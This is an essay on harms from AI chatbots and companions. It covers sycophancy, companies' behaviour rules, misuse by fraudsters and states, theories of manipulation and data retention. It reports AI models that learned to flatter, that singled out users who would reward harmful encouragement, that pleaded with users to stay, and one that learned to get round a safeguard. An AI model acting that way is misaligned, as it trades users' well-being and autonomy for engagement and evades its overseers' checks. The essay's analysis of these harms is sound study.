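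Kirk and colleagues use "socioaffective alignment" to mean fitting an AI system to human goals while allowing for the way the system and its user influence each other. They call one failure of this "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In social reward hacking, an AI system uses emotional cues to shape a person's preferences to get longer conversations, more disclosures or better ratings, at the expense of the person's long-term well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it, which Kirk and colleagues think may be the most worrying case.

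This weakens the case for OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction, because someone dependent on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for years. Kirk and colleagues say designers have to decide whether a chatbot should serve what a person wants today or challenge it when something else would be better for them later. Designers also have to distinguish a genuine change of mind from one the system produced, and weigh the comfort of an AI companion against the human relationships it might displace. One of the paper's suggestions is deliberate friction to discourage people from relying on AI for skills they might otherwise lose.

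The paper offers no formula that a company could use in training, and it acknowledges that much of the research on how people relate to computers comes from single sessions.

### The companies' written rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models using published documents that describe how the models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, tells Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage engagement or reliance that goes against a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants code but doesn't want to learn programming. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

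OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions run out. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

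*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new Spec that is relevant to engagement. The passage criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and says the model should consider what the user might think after more reflection. For example, the model can warn a user that she might later regret sending an angry email. The decision remains hers, because it would be paternalistic for the model to act on its own guess about what she really wanted. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could tell Joan that she has stopped mentioning her friends, but it should not cut her off for her own good.

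Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, sees the Spec as a set of rules for action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasises character. He complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. Emotional dependence produces many such cases, since the same nightly conversation might help one person grieve and keep another from calling a friend.

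Written rules also have to survive training. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

### Who chooses the objective

Critics object that the company decides what to train for, so any repair lasts only as long as the company wants it. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because it attracts users and keeps them engaged, and that market forces alone are unlikely to fix it. The GPT-4o release supports them, since OpenAI set aside its testers' doubts when users liked the model. The overview of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its aims. That motive is weakest when the harm is hard to see, as when a model manipulates two users in a hundred and the other 98 have nothing to complain about.

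Defenders of the training explanation reply that flattery appears even where no one profits from it. The model that Williams and colleagues trained had no customers. Seven of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, often without paying the developer per conversation. But those developers still want people to choose their models, so commercial motives may have played a part.

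Another part of the reply is that companies can act against their users' immediate preferences. OpenAI withdrew the April update, which its test users had liked, though by then people were complaining in public. Published rules make it easier to notice if a company later retreats from them. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a public framework for how OpenAI's models should behave, and anyone can compare it with what ChatGPT does. But outsiders can't see the reward signals or how they are weighted, so they may learn of a change only after it has affected users.

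The training explanation gives governments something specific to regulate. A law can't stop a company from wanting engagement, but it could require a test for sycophancy before each release, as Cheng and colleagues suggest. The test would have to include the kinds of users a model might single out. Williams and colleagues warn that this may require checking the model's replies on the conversations used in training, and normally only the company has those.

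## The case that the harms are overstated

Critics of the business model and critics of training disagree about what causes the harm, but both consider it serious. Sceptics point out that people also feared earlier media, that many adults value their companions, that tragic cases prove little about what causes the harm or how common it is, and that restrictions also hurt people. Few of them deny the harm altogether. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, Alex Ambrose warns against moral panic but accepts that children's suicides show a need for effective rules.

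### Fears about earlier media

In a moral panic, public alarm about something far exceeds the harm it does. The psychologist Amy Orben has described a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which the public and its institutions overreact to one new technology after another and achieve little. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Felix Simon of Oxford and Sacha Altay of the University of Zurich treat the fear that AI would upend elections as part of this cycle. Nearly half the world's population could vote in the elections of 2023 and 2024, and one forecast described a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Simon and Altay conclude that AI mattered much less than politicians' willingness to lie and break norms.

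Skeptics argue that mass persuasion is hard with any tool. In 2017 Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on American campaigning and found that contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on how people voted in general elections. A later campaign showed 1.7 million voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. AI does little to change this because, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* points out, it makes false content cheaper to produce but not to distribute.

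*Don't Panic (Yet)* extends the argument to synthetic intimacy. If AI companions persuade people because they feel like partners, real partners should be very persuasive. Yet most research suggests that couples agree about politics from the start and that their views converge only modestly afterwards, which may itself be due to sharing an income or children rather than persuasion. But this comparison covers only politics. Someone who has little effect on his partner's vote may still strongly influence how she spends money or whom she sees, and a companion app could exploit those decisions too.

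Ambrose says that television, video games and social media also raised fears of addiction, and that research does not support using the word for chatbots. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that chatbot addiction is not an official diagnosis, although many studies borrow the criteria for other behavioural addictions. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) reports on a review by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, who compared 12 studies of robots and chatbots with strict psychological definitions. They found that the studies did not show either true attachment or a distinct addiction.

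Attachment in the strict sense means wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, gaining confidence from them to explore the world, and suffering when they are away. Joan's nightly chats would not by themselves meet that standard. They would become problematic use if she lost control of the habit, let it crowd out other priorities, or continued despite real harm. But the review offers limited reassurance. The records of its original search were lost, and it does not claim to cover every study. A user can also lose sleep and friends without meeting any definition of addiction.

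The sceptics have shifted on persuasion. When experiments found that chatbots could move voters' ratings of candidates, Altay said in an article carried by Brewminate that the effects were "much bigger" than those of classic campaigns. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that AI can change minds but says the hard part is getting people's attention. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, in which a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Simon cites their estimate that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

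Scarce attention protects people from political campaigns more than from the company that runs their chatbot. A campaign has to pay for a few minutes with a voter, while a companion app may have its user's attention every evening. Simon and Altay concede that a company could manipulate its own users for political ends, but they expect regulation to hinder it and think people would notice all but the subtlest attempts.

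Earlier panics also don't prove that this fear is mistaken. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein (2025) told the US Senate that unregulated social media had harmed vulnerable young people, and he urged lawmakers not to repeat the mistake with AI. Ambrose replies that no research shows social media or chatbots damaging health on the scale of cigarettes or alcohol. However, a product may need rules even if it does much less damage than cigarettes.

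A small average effect can also hide severe effects on a few users. Suppose a companion app raises well-being by a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale for 990 users and lowers it by five points for ten others. The average rises by about 0.05 points, so a study that reported only the average would make the app look mildly beneficial.

### The user's own judgement

Adults spend their evenings on novels, games and pets without having to justify it. If a woman knows that her AI companion is software and finds it worth her time and money, an outsider needs a strong reason to overrule her. Users' accounts partly support this argument. Simon and Altay cite interview studies in which people formed emotionally meaningful relationships with chatbots while remaining aware that the chatbots were artificial. Dolan describes a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90 per cent reported loneliness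 and 90 per cent felt moderate to high social support from the app. Some said it gave them companionship and therapeutic relief.

People's distress at losing a companion also suggests that they valued it. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss of Companion*, a systematic review, includes a Spanish study of a Replika forum with more than 70,000 members. After mass deletions, users described grief, helplessness and "losing a lifeline".

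Ambrose adds that one-sided attachments are ordinary. She cites estimates that up to 51 per cent of Americans have had a "parasocial" relationship, meaning an attachment to a celebrity or fictional character who does not know them. But an AI companion, unlike a celebrity or fictional character, replies to each user at any hour and adapts to what the user has just confided.

The main reply is that consent means little when the influence is hidden. Lachman (2026) observes in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* that people can walk away from a used-car salesman because they know he wants to sell them something. A chatbot can hide its pitch and sound like a trusted friend. A user of xAI's companion Ani, for example, could know that the character was artificial without knowing that the company had scripted her to be codependent. People also misjudge what they can see. Participants in the experiments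 by Cheng and colleagues called a flattering chatbot "objective".

Some designs make leaving harder. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes companions that appear to need the user to return every day. It also cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The survey recruited from online groups for companion users, whose members are probably more devoted than most users.

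Grief at losing an AI companion is ambiguous evidence of harm. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares users' anger and distress after Replika removed erotic role play to withdrawal from an addiction. But people also grieve for friends and pets, so the same reaction could come from a relationship that did them good.

Disclosure could make consent better informed, and Ambrose wants the law to require labels on paid content in chatbots' answers, though she also says that most users ignore warning labels. Labelling adverts would not stop a company from designing a chatbot's personality to make users feel guilty for leaving. An argument based on adults' choices also does not justify leaving children unprotected.

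### What tragic cases can prove

When someone dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, the timing alone can't show that the chatbot was responsible. People in despair may be more likely to seek comfort from a chatbot, so despair could explain both the conversations and the death.

A list of cases cannot show how common the harm is. If a chatbot had 100 million users and no effect on suicide, about 10,000 users would still die by suicide each year at an annual rate of 10 per 100,000, and some of them would have talked to it shortly beforehand. To detect an effect, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who did not use it.

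The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) found little evidence that chatbot design causes emotional harm across the population, partly because the technology is so new, but growing evidence that the two are correlated. This lack of proof does not show that chatbots are safe, and the October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes the potential risks of AI companions as "underexplored".

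Individual cases can provide evidence beyond timing. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) discusses suicides in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm and discouraged the person from seeking help. It argues that these harms come directly from the design, because a chatbot that mirrors emotions and tries to agree will also reinforce dangerous thinking. A chat log can show what the chatbot contributed, but not whether the person would otherwise have lived.

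A chatbot can also be one cause among several. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, draw on early clinical observations to suggest that intensive use may destabilise vulnerable people, in rare cases with psychotic symptoms. A person's existing illness would not rule out the chatbot as a cause. Ambrose herself writes that some children killed or severely injured themselves "in part" because of unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

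Rare harms can also affect many people. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) puts the number of chatbot users in the hundreds of millions. If chatbots seriously harmed one in 100,000 of 500 million users, there would be 5,000 victims. A rate that low would be a poor reason to ban chatbots, but it could justify an inexpensive safeguard, such as directing a suicidal user to a crisis line.

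### What restrictions would cost

Ambrose reports that by August 2026 US states were considering nearly 100 bills on chatbots, and Congress several more. She argues that bans would take away support from people who have little else. A shortage of mental-health professionals affects more than 122 million Americans, and a 2025 study she cites found that one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental-health advice. A companion chatbot is also available at night, when a friend or relative may not be. The strength of this objection depends on how good the support is, and Ambrose limits her claim to safe chatbots.

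Age limits also affect adults. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would ban AI companions for people under 18 and require companies to verify users' ages. A company can't tell which users are children without checking everyone. The more accurate checks require people to reveal their identity, and some adults have no government ID. A law meant to protect people who confide in chatbots could therefore increase surveillance by linking their legal names to what they say. Ambrose would instead let parents mark a child's device so that apps receive a signal that the user is under age, and adults wouldn't have to prove their age.

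Ambrose also opposes bans on targeted advertising, because the advertising pays for free services that poorer families use. ITIF describes itself as independent and nonpartisan, but her report does not name the organization's donors. To judge how disinterested her advice is, readers would need to know whether any of those donors sell targeted advertising.

A broader objection concerns free speech. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy on AI systems that "steer" their answers towards aims users do not expect. Under it, developers who failed to disclose this clearly would probably be guilty of false advertising. In Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller argues that the US Constitution protects this steering as a form of editing. He cites Supreme Court rulings that gave full protection to video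 games and to platforms' choices about what to show. He also objects that the FTC did not identify any deceived consumers.

One of Fentonmiller's examples is Truthly, a chatbot that openly promotes a Catholic outlook and also advertises that it tells the truth. Users might struggle to reconcile the two, so disclosing the outlook might not protect the company from charges for giving religious answers. His objection is strong where steering expresses a point of view, but weaker where a company secretly steers a lonely user towards a more expensive subscription. Fentonmiller himself approves of the FTC's action against DoNotPay, which promoted its "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human one.

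Bills in New York and California would restrict sycophancy, which Ambrose considers too subjective to regulate because what one user finds polite, another finds flattering. She adds that only 9 per cent of Claude's answers are sycophantic, but Anthropic found a much higher rate in conversations about relationships. A law could also use a narrower test, such as comparing answers with Reddit readers' verdicts, as Cheng and colleagues did.

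Many remedies restrict companies rather than users. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* describes laws and proposals that would require companies to take reasonable steps to detect suicidal thoughts, or would give companies a "duty of loyalty" not to create emotional dependence. Under such rules, an adult could still talk to an AI companion at any hour without showing identification.

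Ambrose supports crisis referrals and parental controls over features that reward children for staying longer, but she opposes broad duties of care or loyalty. She expects companies that fear lawsuits to cut off helpful conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality, leaving users without that support. A rule against a specific practice, such as making a companion plead when its user says goodbye, would be less risky because a company could obey it without avoiding any subject.

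## The case that deliberate misuse is worse, and whether intent matters

On the security view, the most serious danger comes from an owner, state or criminal who deliberately uses an AI system to harm people. A company that depends on subscriptions has some reason to keep its customers solvent and reasonably content. But a fraudster can take a victim's savings and disappear, and a government that harasses a dissident wants him to suffer. Fraudsters and governments already use chatbots, but it is often unclear how much the AI adds to the harm they do.

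### Grok and its owner's instructions

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone altered Grok's system prompt, and the chatbot began to raise "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. When a user on X asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then began discussing the supposed persecution of white South Africans, according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025). xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response, against company policy. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

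Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the prompt change got past xAI's review process and that the company promised extra checks on its employees. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI gave the same explanation for a February incident. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok began using that name in July and that xAI removed another directive.

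The known effect of the May episode was a public backlash, with no measured change in anyone's beliefs. Users noticed quickly because the replies were so out of place. An instruction that applied only when people asked about South Africa would have been much harder to notice.

### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich measured the effect of covert AI persuasion by posting AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view.

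The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. For some posts, a model inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The system used this profile to generate 16 candidate replies, and another model chose between them in a knockout tournament. Other posts received replies written without a profile or by a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

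Replies based on a profile of the poster earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for replies without one, 9 per cent for the model trained on successful comments, and 3 per cent for human commenters. Surveillance of the posters therefore added almost nothing, since the one-point gap is well within the margin of error. Even without a profile, the replies did better than about 96 per cent of the forum's most successful regular commenters.

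These figures may overstate how persuasive the arguments were. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they discarded posts that later disappeared. A delta records a public concession, which may not last. The accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A claim of personal experience can persuade where the same argument without it would not, and the published rates do not separate the effect of the claim from that of the argument.

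The researchers defended the deception by arguing that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that people come to the forum to hear opposing arguments. They had also checked every comment for harmful content. The university formally warned the principal investigator but judged the risks minimal. It later told 404 Media that the results would remain unpublished, while Reddit considered legal action (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

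The case is difficult for anyone who judges harms by motive. The researchers wanted to warn the public about covert AI persuasion, but the people they argued with had much the same experience as a propagandist's targets.

### States that monitor and harass people

OpenAI has banned some accounts whose users wanted help with surveillance. IT Brew (2025) quotes the company's description of a user, possibly in China, who asked ChatGPT for project plans and promotional material for a tool that would monitor social media. The user said the tool was for a government client. OpenAI reported no actual monitoring with its models.

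Users of other accounts asked ChatGPT for a system to collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download videos for analysis and send out risk alerts. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) says ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. The users' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, though OpenAI could not establish who employed them. The requests show what these users wanted, but not whether anyone built the system.

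A refusal by one company may not stop a determined state. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's reports described a wider effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on the operation's own computers.

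The campaign against Takaichi seems to have failed. OpenAI found YouTube videos with no more than four views each. But audience size is a poor measure of harm to a dissident, because a fake obituary can frighten its subject even if hardly anyone else reads it. The same user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the activist Jie Lijian, and a website with private details of more than 20 dissidents. OpenAI found material online that matched both descriptions.

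A Russian operation that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 reached much further. OpenAI rates influence operations on a scale from one to six, and this was the first level-five operation it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America and worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior.

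They also used it to forge leaked documents, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). But much of the centre's published material was original research by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The highest-rated operation thus seems to have depended heavily on people and a plausible front.

Democratic governments may want AI for monitoring too. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department were in dispute over domestic surveillance. The dispute shows that a model's supplier can be an obstacle to such monitoring, though it does not show that any took place.

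### Romance fraud and the forecast of intimate propaganda

Romance fraud is the clearest case of synthetic intimacy deliberately used against people. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a network, very probably in Cambodia, that aimed advertisements for a fake dating service at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and asked each man what sort of woman and relationship he wanted. It then sent him to Telegram, where human operators and automated replies continued the seduction.

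A "mentor" then pressed the victim to pay for "missions", such as supporting a chosen woman in a competition, and each cost more than the last. The scammers also used ChatGPT to write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the sum they hoped to extract at the end. Once a victim had sent all he could, they blocked him.

OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, based mainly on what the scammers typed, which it could not verify. It also thinks targeted advertising was a key reason the scam reached victims, so the chatbot was only one part of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had described another Cambodian scam network that used AI to make its existing work more efficient. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that criminals in the Cambodian town of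 Poipet had used ChatGPT for romance fraud and fake investments.

OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. But this only compares the number of uses, and one successful fraud can cost more than many correct warnings save.

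A state could use the fraudster's method to spread propaganda. The scholar Ilan Manor describes this threat in *AI Companions and the Threat of Weaponized Synthetic Intimacy*, published by E-International Relations. He imagines a Russian companion app that offers mental-health support while gently presenting the war in Ukraine as self-defence against NATO. Journalists and officials could not see or answer the propaganda because the conversations are private. A user whom the companion had helped through a divorce might also refuse to believe that it was spreading propaganda.

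This is a forecast, and Manor's examples are hypothetical. He expects the cost to be modest, because a new app can run on an existing model. But the app would still have to attract users, and many of the operations that OpenAI has exposed have struggled to reach people. A state might do better to take over a companion that people already love, or to pressure its owner.

The security view has good evidence about the motives of people who misuse AI platforms, but much less about the effects of that misuse. OpenAI's reports cover only the operations it catches on its own platform, and more skilful ones may escape notice. The reports also cannot show that deliberate misuse does more damage than ordinary use, because that would require measuring the damage from both.

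### Misuse, accident and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) sort risks by cause, because different causes call for different remedies. Misuse occurs when a person uses AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, and the remedy is to change that person's motives, incentives or access. An accident occurs when a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, and the remedy is more careful or competent engineering. Structural risk arises from the incentives and competition surrounding a technology. Correcting one person's behaviour may barely reduce it, because the next person in the job will face the same pressure.

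Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for an emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

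The romance scam is plainly misuse, while critics of the business model are describing a structural problem. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o looks like an accident, since the company did not intend to make the model flatter users. But it released the update despite some testers' doubts because users liked it, so commercial pressure may also have contributed. Classifying harms as misuse, accident or structural helps with choosing a remedy, but it does not rank them by severity, since a structural problem that slightly hurts millions of people could be worse than a fraud that ruins hundreds.

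### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Fraud is wrong on almost any theory of manipulation, but theorists disagree about influence that the target can see, such as messages from an AI companion begging its user to stay.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decisions by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. Persuasion, which offers reasons the target can weigh, and coercion, which leaves only one reasonable option, are both open. People who discover they have been manipulated feel "played" because they did not understand why they were acting as they did. For Susser and colleagues, the deeper harm is to autonomy, which can suffer even if the victim loses no money.

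On this account, surveillance is a tool of manipulation, since a manipulator can use a record of someone's fears to work out how to influence them. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report, based on internal Facebook documents, that the company could tell when young people felt "stressed", "useless" or like a "failure". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at them.

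Open guilt trips are harder for the theory to explain. Susser and colleagues suspect that they are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. Once people recognise an influence, they can take it into account.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, replies that guilt trips can work even when the target recognizes them. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk adds that if manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman stops manipulating his customer when the customer notices what he is doing. Whether the salesman manipulated someone would then depend on how alert that person was. Governments might also conclude that they should educate the public instead of acting against the salesman.

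Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the chosen method reveals any reasons that person may have for it. A company that picks a farewell message solely because it keeps people online would meet this definition, even if every user understood the trick. The definition is broad enough that it may also cover parents who distract a toddler to get his coat on. Klenk accepts that much manipulation is permissible, so his definition needs a separate account of which manipulation is wrong.

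Researchers still use the older idea that manipulation is hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards a hidden objective, and tests whether an interface that discloses the manipulation can weaken its effect on beliefs. Such a warning suits hidden influence, but would do less for the daughter in Klenk's example, who already knew about the influence. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes the middle position that covertness is a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

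### Four tests applied to three cases

An AI system might manipulate people without anyone intending it, which complicates the question further. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four things to look for.

The first is an incentive, which exists if influencing people in a certain way raises the system's reward during training. Researchers can diagram the system's message, the user's state and the reward, with arrows showing what affects what. If a path runs from the message through the user's guilt to the reward, the system has an incentive to make the user feel guilty, though it may never learn to do so.

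Intent, as Carroll and colleagues define it, does not require consciousness. A system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. One possible check is to change the consequences of the behaviour. If an AI companion's pleas no longer delay goodbyes, and it switches to another tactic that does delay them, it is behaving as though it had a plan. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible whether or not the system has intent.

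Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm means they are worse off than they would have been without the influence. That comparison is difficult because people's beliefs and habits change anyway, and observers may disagree about whether a change is for the worse.

The fraudster's bot meets all four tests for manipulation if we count its operators along with the software. The operators stood to gain money, planned each step, hid who they were and left their victims poorer. The model alone looks different, since it was following instructions and nothing suggests that its training rewarded fraud. Carroll and colleagues devised the tests for manipulation that no human intends, so in a fraud case they add little to the ordinary question of what the fraudster did.

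Whether the companion that pleads with a departing user had an incentive to do so depends on how the company trained it. If longer sessions raised its reward, it had one. If it merely copied lovers' farewells from novels, it may not have. The user can see the plea, but the commercial reason for it may be hidden. Carroll and colleagues call influence that people notice but do not assent to coercion, which fits badly here because the user can still close the app. Klenk's account handles this case better. Five more minutes of chat may do one user no harm, while another who hears the plea every night may lose a good deal of sleep.

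The model that learned flattery clearly had an incentive, because approval raised its reward, but whether it had intent is uncertain. The model that Williams and colleagues trained singled out the few users who would reward harmful encouragement, which is too systematic to be chance. But training could produce that pattern without the model planning anything when it writes a reply. The flattery is unusually covert, since even the developers may not know of it. To show harm, researchers need a comparison like the one Cheng and colleagues made between flattering and challenging chatbots.

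The cases also differ in practical ways.

| | Fraudster's bot | Companion that pleads | Model that learned flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | The fraudster | The company, if the user stays or pays | The company, through good ratings and return visits |
| Who can detect the harm | The victim, often after paying; banks; the AI company | The user sees the plea, but only the company sees its effect across users | Researchers or the company, by comparing replies; rarely the user |
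| What proves it | Prompts, false identities and payment records | Design documents and trials with and without the plea | Training records and tests with different kinds of user |
| Remedy that fits | Banned accounts, prosecution, warnings | A rule against the practice, checked by audits | A corrected reward and tests before release |

Intent makes a harm easier to prove. The scammers wrote down what they hoped to take from each man, while an accidental harm leaves no record of a plan. Intent also makes a harm harder to stop in one respect, because a banned fraudster can open a new account or switch to another company's model. But a model can also learn during training to get round a safeguard, as the booking model did when it stopped lying and began to discourage travel.

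Intent matters less to how much people suffer. Someone who gives up a friendship on bad advice loses the friend whether a propagandist wrote the advice or a model's training rewarded it. A fraud victim learns that his money is gone, but a flattered user may never suspect anything, so a complaints line that works for fraud will miss much of the harm from flattery.

A law that requires proof of intent would miss manipulation that nobody intended. Carroll and colleagues point out that manipulating a financial market is illegal in the United States only if it is intentional, while the United Kingdom has no such requirement. EU law on AI partly avoids this problem by covering a system's "objective or effect". Intent still matters for punishment, since it would be unjust to treat an engineer who overlooked a side effect the same as someone who set out to steal from lonely people.

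### When a company knows and carries on

Many real cases fall between accidental harm and deliberate misuse. Integrity Institute's *Artificial Intimacy* describes a spectrum from the "highly cynical and intentional" to the "benign and accidental". A company that learns what its product does can move along this spectrum without changing the product.

A hypothetical companion app has 200,000 users. The company randomly gives half of them a version that pleads with them to stay when they say goodbye, and their sessions get longer. Later, 900 of these users say they have tried and failed to cut down their use, compared with 600 of the others. The company has good evidence that the plea causes trouble for about 300 people, but keeps it because revenue has risen.

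The harm was an accident before the trial, but it is now a known side effect that the company has chosen to accept. The company still differs from the fraudster, whose plan fails if the victim loses nothing. It would be just as pleased if those 300 people had stayed longer and come to no harm.

The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, argues that a manipulator need not intend to manipulate, only intend some aim and be reckless about the means. On that view the trial matters a great deal, because a company that has seen the figures can't claim ignorance. On Klenk's view the company was already manipulating people when it first chose the plea without caring whether it gave them a reason to stay, and the figures only make its conduct worse.

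GPT-4o is a milder case, because OpenAI had not measured any harm before releasing the update and soon withdrew it. A company that ran the hypothetical trial and then kept the plea for a year would have much less excuse.

A rule that punished only companies that know of a harm would reward those that never look for it. Companies also hold the evidence. Carroll and colleagues note that firms rarely let outsiders study the effects of their recommendation systems, since the findings might damage their reputations. Requiring companies to run such studies themselves and keep the results would remove the advantage of not knowing.

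Carroll and colleagues also suggest that a social media company could ask people how much time they want to spend on its service next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. A companion app could do the same. If Joan says two hours a week and the plea helps keep her there for ten, the company can hardly claim to give her what she asked for. Her later approval would be weaker evidence in its favour, because by then the companion may have changed what she wants.

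## What AI platforms learn about their users and who else obtains it

Long before chatbots existed, companies could learn a great deal about people from what they typed. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, replacing their names with numbers, and reporters identified one of them, a widow in Georgia, from her searches. AI can add to this surveillance in two ways. People may tell a chatbot things they would never type into a search box, and a language model can analyze what people have written anywhere and draw conclusions from it at low cost. The evidence for the second is much stronger.

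### What the companies keep

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 policies and help pages from six American companies, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six appear to train their models on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic asked for permission first until September 2025. Amazon's written policies don't mention AI training, so the evidence for Amazon is a notice inside its chatbot. Business customers generally get better terms. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on an organisation's chats unless the organisation opts in. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks in language models, xAI also trains on Grok users' data by default.

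The six companies differ more in how long they keep chats and how they treat teenagers.

| Company | How long it keeps chats | Teenagers' chats |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Indefinitely | Probably used for training |
| Anthropic | 30 days if the user opts out of training, otherwise five years | No accounts for under-18s |
| Google | 18 months unless the user changes the setting; three years for chats that human reviewers have read | Used for training only if the teenager opts in |
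| Meta | As long as Meta considers necessary | Probably used for training |
| Microsoft | Deletes them periodically | Not used for training |
| OpenAI | Indefinitely | Probably used for training |

Even the companies that limit how long they keep chats appear to keep some indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks. King and colleagues inferred the entries marked "Probably" in the last column. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accept users from the age of 13 and don't mention treating minors' chats differently.

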